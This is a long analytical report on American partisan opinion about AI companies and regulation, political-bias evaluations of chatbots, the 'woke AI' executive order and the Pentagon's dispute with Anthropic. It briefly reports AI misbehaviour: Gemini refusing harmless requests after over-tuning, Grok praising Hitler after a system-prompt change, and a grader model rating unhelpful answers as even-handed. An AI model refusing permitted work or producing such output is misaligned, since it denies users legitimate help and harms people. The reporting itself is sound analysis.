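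The 2022 thought experiment could be adapted for this purpose. Republicans and Democrats would read that an ordinary public vote will decide how a chatbot answers questions about school vouchers. A third of them would learn that the vote went their way, a third that it went against them, and a third would learn nothing about the result. All of them would then say how much they support using the vote. If people who don't know the result support the vote in proportion to their chance of winning, then

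Assumed chance of winning = (support with no result − support after losing) / (support after winning − support after losing)

With invented averages of 4.2 after winning, 3.2 after losing and 4.1 with no result, the assumed chance of winning is (4.1 − 3.2) / (4.2 − 3.2), or 90%. One party might have good reason to be that confident, but if both parties came out at 90%, at least one would be badly mistaken, because their real chances can't add up to more than 100%.

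## Has the party divide spread to AI companies and safety rules?

American polls from 2025 and 2026 show party gaps in views of AI companies and the laws that might restrain them. Some of these gaps are new. The gaps don't seem to come from complaints about slanted chatbots, and on several questions most Republicans and most Democrats still give the same answer.

### Republicans think better of OpenAI

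The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the most visible brands in America by reputation. Axios reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall, and OpenAI ranked 68th.

Republicans now rate OpenAI higher than Democrats do. Yet in ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Republicans saw a left lean at every company, and readers as a whole saw the strongest one at OpenAI. If people judged these companies mainly by the slant of their chatbots, Democrats would rate OpenAI higher. The perceived lean may still make the gap narrower than it would otherwise be, but it can't explain the gap's direction.

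Anthropic's result is harder to interpret. Republicans didn't rate the company far below where Democrats did, even though it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps the dispute lowered its rating among Republicans and cancelled out a rise like OpenAI's. Or few people may know Anthropic well enough to hold a partisan opinion of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer use Claude. A 2024 score for Anthropic would help to tell these explanations apart, but Axios doesn't give one.

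### Confidence changed sides

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the government and in companies to handle AI well. The survey was for the Pew Research Center, whose main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

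| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Subtracting the Republican figure from the Democratic one in each year shows how far the parties moved relative to each other:

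Government: (74 − 61) − (54 − 70) = 29 points

Companies: (65 − 53) − (59 − 60) = 13 points

The share of all adults who lacked confidence in companies was 59% in both years, so the total alone does not show that anything changed.

The largest change is in answers to the question about the government, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. People who lack confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI may simply lack confidence in whoever runs it.

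An earlier Pew survey, which asked the same people about several regulators, supports this reading. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Someone who thought AI was harmless or impossible to regulate would have little reason to prefer one regulator to another. Because the parties split in opposite directions, much of the difference must come from how they see the US government and the EU.

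### Other reasons to like or dislike an AI company

The presidency can't explain the shift in opinions of AI companies as directly, because voters don't choose the companies' leaders. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans. The companies' own conduct could matter too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and DiGiuseppe and Robison cited the donation in the warning that made Democrats harder for ChatGPT to persuade. Democrats who hold the donation against OpenAI are reacting to the company's politics rather than its models' values.

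Axios also mentions jobs. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. That difference is too small to explain much of OpenAI's gap. Suppose that people who expect harm rate OpenAI 30 points lower than everyone else does, which would be a very large penalty. The contribution to the party gap would be

(0.40 − 0.32) × 30 = 2.4 points

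The observed gap is 12 points. Age probably explains even less. Younger voters lean left and worry more about entry-level jobs, but the share expecting harm was only 5 points higher in Generation Z than among baby boomers (42% compared with 37%). Worries about jobs could still matter in ways the question didn't measure, for example if Democrats who feel safe in their own jobs blame OpenAI for threatening other people's.

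A future change of president would be a better test than these calculations. The gaps should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president if the party in office drives these opinions, but an election alone shouldn't change them much if Republicans and Democrats are responding to the views the models express.

### Majorities in both parties, with gaps between them

Pollsters have also reported much agreement between the parties. In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

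But the parties had moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats, so Pew may have asked just as the two trends were crossing. By June 2026 the figure for all adults was 52%, according to the research firm SSRS, but that total doesn't show whether the parties have stayed close or moved apart.

Opinions on the pace of AI suggest that Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, but the share was 22 points higher among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The poll took place about two weeks after Trump had dismissed safety warnings,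 which may have discouraged some Republicans from agreeing with them, but a single poll taken afterwards can't show whether it did.

Support for checking models before release is also broad. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a government-run "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 64% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 63% of independents supported it. The article quotes only part of the question and doesn't say who paid for the poll.

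The quoted part doesn't mention costs, delays or what would happen to a model that failed. The timing may also have helped with Republicans, because Trump had signed an order on June 2 asking developers to submit their models for review voluntarily. And the gap itself is uncertain. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 points, but each party is only part of the sample. If each made up a third of it, the margin on the difference between them would be about

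4.2 × √3 × √2 ≈ 10 points

The true gap could then be anywhere from about 2 points to about 22.

A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about regulation more generally. Majorities across party lines thought the government had not done enough, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. ScienceBlog, apparently describing the same survey, puts the shares at 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. This question has the same problem as Pew's, since a Democrat may say the government has done too little either because she wants more rules or because she dislikes the government.

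| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (2025) | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Supports formal review before release | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% | 24 |

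Every opinion in the table is held by at least half of each party. The Star-Telegram presented its result as bipartisan support and Pew presented its result as a partisan shift, although the party gaps are similar, at 12 and 13 points. Neither description is wrong. Someone counting votes for a law would care most about the majorities, but the gaps matter more for judging whether party shapes opinion. Judged by the gaps, party is related to every opinion in the table except general concern.

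The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should prioritize. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both, and on promoting innovation. They disagreed more about other goals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. The parties have long disagreed about these goals, and would probably do so over any large industry.

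Of the ideas in these polls, human control comes closest to an alignment target. It has support on both sides, but the question doesn't specify which humans would be in control, and supporters may disagree once they know. Trump insists that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI, and 67% of adults disapprove of how he handles it. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

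### Quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, with extra respondents in Michigan and five Republican states. Participants read quotations about AI in random order, without learning who had said them. Hiding the names avoided a problem with most polls, which can't separate people's views of an idea from their views of the person they associate with it.

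| Speaker (not shown to participants) | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump adviser | The US must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
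| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Only the Pope's quotation proposes values for the systems themselves. He asks for AI that reflects "justice, solidarity, and a genuine reverence for life." A progressive could read that as a call for social justice, and an opponent of abortion as a defence of the unborn. This may be partly why the quotation was popular, much as people in the 2022 surveys preferred the instruction to do whatever is best for society.

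Toscano and Stone report these results only for all voters together, so we can't tell whether Republicans and Democrats responded differently to the quotations. Because participants didn't see the speakers' names, the test also couldn't measure the effect of elite cues. If half the participants had seen the names, comparing the two halves would have shown how much knowing the speaker affected agreement. For example, a Democrat might like Hawley's sentence about the working man less if she knew it was his.

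The institute has a stake in the subject because it had publicly opposed pre-emption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, though they did not have to weigh that protection against anything else. Support for regulation was strong among both Trump and Harris voters.

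In an experiment within the same survey, each participant considered a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one of three positions: making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need. Participants said whether the position made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Voters on both sides said they were more likely to support candidates who favoured liability.

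Republicans disagreed with one another about pre-emption. In the most strongly Republican states, Trump voters turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Trump had signed an executive order calling for a national framework with a minimal burden on AI companies. But the question apparently described only the candidate's position, and many participants may not have connected it with Trump, so the result doesn't show that his voters rejected his lead. Toscano and Stone grouped the states this way after noticing a difference in their data, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in another survey.

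### The fight over safety law in late 2026

Politicians had clearer positions than voters, and these were harder to sort by party. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and more oversight. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as entirely committed to building faster and regulating less, and Democrats as alarmed but divided over what to do.

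Some lawmakers wanted to go much further than the companies did. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent allied with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Other Democrats asked for a special committee or federal safety reviews.

Republicans were divided too. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the same day, the Republican leader in the Senate, John Thune, said guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate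 in Michigan, wanted to slow development. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

Several alliances crossed party lines:

- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports.
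- Sanders and Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, both called for more oversight (Hale (2026), in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).
- The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
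- After Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged a moratorium on data centres, which Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed in a bill backed by other Democrats (Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026)).

Party still mattered despite these alliances. Kight and colleagues observe that the alarm in Congress was mostly among Democrats, and the main obstacle to a law was a Republican president with a veto. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. The Senate negotiators' draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That trade could have been unpopular, since 62% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies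 survey wanted states to stay free to regulate AI.

The industry was also split. On November 30 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued the same day for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies write to suit themselves. He argued that makers of small custom models could not absorb the fixed costs as big labs could. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates replied that small models anyone can download and alter are also dangerous. Congress had passed no legislation on the issue eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal.

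Sacks's objection is about competition, and a person of either party could accept or reject it. None of the reported disputes over these bills depended on whether chatbots lean left. The polls didn't include questions about what values a model should have, so they can't rule out a connection in voters' minds. But they show that Republicans trust the AI companies more than Democrats do and are less eager to restrain them, which is the opposite of what one would expect if complaints about slant were driving opinions on safety.

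More than half of each party says that AI is developing too fast and that the government has done too little to regulate it, but the party gaps on these questions are among the widest. Americans also divide by party over whom they trust to govern AI, and over how much weight to give the environment and competition with China. The parties are close on human control and protecting workers, and voters on both sides favour liability for harm to children. That agreement may not last once a law names an enforcer, because the party with less confidence in the federal government became the one with more within two years, in answers to the same question.

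## How have governments and companies responded to charges of bias?

The US government has responded to the charge that chatbots are "woke" by making avoidance of such bias a condition for selling AI to federal agencies. AI companies have responded mainly by testing their own models and publishing rules about politics. Some chatbots did change, but there is little evidence that the tests or rules changed what users think of the chatbots.

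### From Gemini's images to a presidential order

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from the 1940s got soldiers of several races. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request like "football players", but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

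Gemini's pictures were an unusually good example for anyone who thought developers were putting their values ahead of accuracy. They came from a deliberate adjustment, whereas a political lean can come from training text that nobody chose for its politics. They also contained a factual error that people in either party could recognise.

Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. Without naming Gemini, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order also cites a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and another that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump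 signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order covers only the LLMs that federal agencies buy, and leaves the private market alone. Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

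The second principle is narrower than the word "neutrality" suggests. A lean that a model picks up from its pre-training data isn't intentional, so it might not break the rule. A deliberate lean may also be acceptable if the developer discloses it, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). An agency could still object that a model with either kind of lean manipulates its answers, because the order doesn't define manipulation.

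### What agencies must ask for

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to turn these principles into instructions for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for LLMs. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report biased answers.

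An agency that wants more information can ask how training affected the model's accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling contradictory evidence, which outputs the filters block, and whether the vendor changed anything to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

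Vought doesn't set a pass mark or say where the political middle is. Two months earlier, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) had noted that it wasn't clear how companies could comply with the order. The guidance made the minimum fairly easy to meet, since large developers already publish most of those documents. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because results depend so much on the method, and vendors can choose a test they do well on. Google's models, for example, came last in Rozado's ranking, but readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated them close to neutral.

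Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force since March 11, 2026, the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The order and guidance changed what vendors must disclose to federal buyers. It's harder to say whether they changed any model's answers, because companies replace their models every few months for many reasons. In a test The Washington Post ran three months after the deadline, several mainstream chatbots still gave only left-leaning arguments in a large share of their answers. The test used commercial models, though, and an agency can add its own instructions.

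### Does the order's definition take a side?

There is a reasonable case for the order. A buyer is entitled to specify what it wants, and officials who use a chatbot to draft letters or summarise research are supposed to serve people of every party. Hidden judgments are also the hardest for users to correct for. The ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, so a model secretly built to favour conservatives would break it too. The order also directs the budget office to leave vendors room for different approaches and to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

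The main objection to the order is that the only dogma it names, DEI, is associated with liberals. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which many liberals would also oppose. But it also includes "incorporating" concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. These ideas are contested, and some are subjects of empirical research. If an official asks a chatbot why two groups of job applicants have different success rates, a truthful answer would have to discuss the evidence for and against unconscious bias. The order doesn't make clear whether discussing a concept counts as incorporating it, so its principle of truth-seeking could conflict with its definition of DEI.

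The list includes no idea associated with the right. A similar order from a Democratic president naming Christian nationalism would have had the same fault.

Brookings contrasts Trump's order with an earlier one in which Joe Biden warned that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". Trump called that concern with equity a toxic ideology. Both presidents wanted to prevent bias, but they disagreed about what it was. Biden's approach was to correct models that treated groups unequally, while under Trump's the correction itself could be the bias, as it was in Gemini's pictures.

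Vought's guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which makes it sound more even-handed. The words may have been cut only for brevity. The order still applies, so a cautious vendor would read both documents.

Democrats have worried that companies will move their models to the right to keep federal business. In the summer of 2025, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to AI companies urging them to resist the order, which he considered unconstitutional. Any shift could also affect users outside government, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers. A vague standard adds to the pressure, since vendors unsure of what it prohibits may avoid anything that might violate it. So far there is little evidence of such a shift. Among major chatbots, Grok moved most clearly to the right, but Elon Musk was complaining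 about "woke" AI well before the order.

### OpenAI's 500 prompts

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, each with five questions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, then checks each answer for five faults:

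- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's bias scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models cut bias by about 30%. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't score a perfect 0.

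This idea of bias covers more than a lean to the left or right. A chatbot that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would still score badly. The score also depends on OpenAI's idea of objectivity, because the company's own rules shaped both the guide answers and the grader's instructions. The grader can mark an answer down for leaving out a view only if it treats that view as legitimate, and the two parties often disagree about which views are legitimate.

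OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That figure counts recipes and computer code along with everything else. If 1% of answers were about politics (an invented figure), the limit for those answers would be

0.01% / 1% = 1%

If only 0.1% of conversations were about politics, the rate of bias among them would be 10%. Outsiders can't work out the real figure because OpenAI hasn't published the share of political conversations. They can't repeat the main test either, because the company published only examples of the prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

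The 30% improvement is evidence that outputs changed, by OpenAI's own measure. But a later model, GPT-5.5, still usually gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's 30-word test.

OpenAI's test also doesn't measure users' perceptions, since no users rated the answers. Hall suggested to Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust the models in response. That would address trust more directly than having a model grade the answers, but it could also reward answers that only sound neutral.

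### Anthropic's opposing pairs

Anthropic published its test on November 13, 2025, under more open political pressure. In October, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of producing "woke AI" and trying to force it on the public through regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a long statement that its models were not politically biased, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Fortune (2025) connected the test with the administration's campaign.

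The pressure probably affected the timing and publicity of companies' work on bias more than the work itself. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) dates Anthropic's training for political even-handedness to early 2024 and its reports on political bias to February 2025, both before Trump's order. Part of this training rewards Claude for answers that fit written traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative.

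The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the two answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores low for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses the request.

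| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

A model can be even-handed on this test without giving balanced answers, as long as it argues equally well for whichever side the user asks for. Gemini scored highest for even-handedness but acknowledged the other side less often than most other models. On the Washington Post's open questions, a later Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while a later Claude often gave only the left's. This is consistent with Claude's high score on the paired prompts, since a chatbot can write good essays for both parties and still lean left when nobody specifies a side.

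Anthropic was using its own model to grade competitors' models, so it checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong about what people will find fair, and models have been poor at predicting that. The biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked.

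The comparison between companies also wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the result.

Outsiders can check much more of this test than of OpenAI's, because Anthropic released the prompts and the grader's instructions. They still can't see how much the training traits contributed. By April 2026, two newer models had scored 95% and 96%, about the same as before, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Scores this high leave little room for the test to show further improvement. By then, Anthropic was working with three outside organisations, among them the Foundation for American Innovation, on a wider review that includes political conversations.

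### Anthropic's written rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how Claude should think and behave that the company uses in training. Anthropic wants people of every political view to see Claude as fair, and "rightly" so. The word "rightly" matters because a chatbot could seem fair by telling each user what they want to hear, while a fair one might still be seen as biased.

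By default, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, much as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should stay accurate on sensitive topics and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus".

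That last condition requires Claude to make a difficult judgment. People disagree about whether some questions are settled, and those who reject a consensus regard the decision that one exists as political.

Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults. A debate-practice service, for example, can turn off balanced perspectives and have Claude argue one side. A voter who uses Claude through another company's product may therefore get answers with a political slant that Anthropic didn't choose.

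As a response to charges of bias, the changes in Anthropic's constitution for Claude were small and mainly affected stated policy. Its list of political behaviours closely follows the one Anthropic published in November, and scores on the paired prompts barely changed between the two rounds of testing. Critics can, however, use the constitution as a public standard against which to compare Claude's answers.

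### Meta, Grok and chatbots for conservatives

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and blamed the training data available on the internet. It wanted Llama to understand and articulate both sides. Meta reported that the new model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7%, and showed a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor. In a later test by Anthropic, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, the most of any model tested. The two companies used different prompts, so both figures could be correct, but Meta's improvement may be specific to the test it chose.

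xAI went further and changed how willing its chatbot was to offend. In July 2025 it added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the line. The line may not have been the only cause, since xAI's apology blamed other instructions. Either way, a general instruction had effects that its wording didn't suggest.

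Later tests found Grok more conservative on some measures, but readers in Hall's second round of ratings placed it furthest to the left. Republicans on X still used Grok for fact-checks more than Democrats did, so its appeal to them may come more from its owner and reputation than from the text it produces.

Some chatbots are openly for conservative users. Trump's media company offers Truth Search, which uses technology from the search company Perplexity, and Gab offers Arya. The Brookings quizzes showed that Truth Search is less conservative than its branding suggests, and the Washington Post's test showed the same for Arya. Choosing sources or writing new instructions evidently doesn't remove everything a model learned in training. These products do address one objection to hidden bias, since Arya's users can guess which political side it is meant to favor.

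### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious government action against an AI company over its values had little to do with left-right politics. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei's reasons were that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

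On February 27, 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label from a law about sabotage by adversaries. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic's two restrictions have no bearing on how Claude answers questions about abortion or taxes, though Trump's words make the dispute sound like another complaint about slant. A conservative who distrusts government surveillance could support one of them, and a progressive who trusts the armed forces could oppose both. The restrictions were contract terms, not part of the model, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The White House's neutrality guidance didn't apply because it exempts national security systems.

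Officials nevertheless began to object to the model's values as well as the contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memo that Claude was a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". According to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he then told CNBC that Anthropic had a different "policy preference" that was "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he feared soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour, and that he denied the measure was a punishment.

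Michael was right that a contract can't cover every situation, and that a model trained to have values may act on them in those it doesn't cover. A buyer can't determine those values by inspecting the model's weights. But this is true of every LLM, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other black box. The constitution was also written for Anthropic's general-access models, while the department used separate models called Claude Gov. The department could test each model before using it, and Anthropic couldn't alter a model after delivery.

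Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the president's and Hegseth's actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The judge, Rita Lin, doubted that anyone really feared sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to cooperate. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

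Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The America First Policy Institute, which published the response, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but is concerned about a company that supplies the military while keeping a say in what the military does.

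The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation under the second law and said that Anthropic's refusal of the terms had prompted the designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that unpredictable technology and an untrusted vendor might be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the same two ruled for the government. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they considered weighing the risks of new technology part of the secretary's job. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear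 the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Neither side's position has much support in the surveys by Hobbhahn and colleagues. People disliked letting an AI's maker decide its values and were wary of letting a government user decide them. The surveys didn't cover military use, though, and people might feel differently about that.

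Agencies began switching off Claude within days, but there is no sign that the dispute changed its answers to political questions. The effect on the company's reputation is unclear because the small party gap in the Axios Harris poll has more than one possible explanation. If the September ruling stands, it may let a government exclude a supplier largely because it distrusts how that supplier shapes its models. A future Democratic administration could then use the same power against a company whose chatbot it considers too far to the right.

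## Can people who disagree politically agree on a target for AI?

People with opposing political values could share an AI system if they agreed on how it should handle their disagreements. Some researchers have looked for fair ways to choose an AI's principles, and others for a kind of answer that both sides could accept. Partisan expectations could undermine each proposal in a different way. The best evidence so far favours including both sides' arguments in the same answer, at least for American disputes over values.

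### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't prove it to everyone else. People who reason carefully still disagree about how to live, which the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality.

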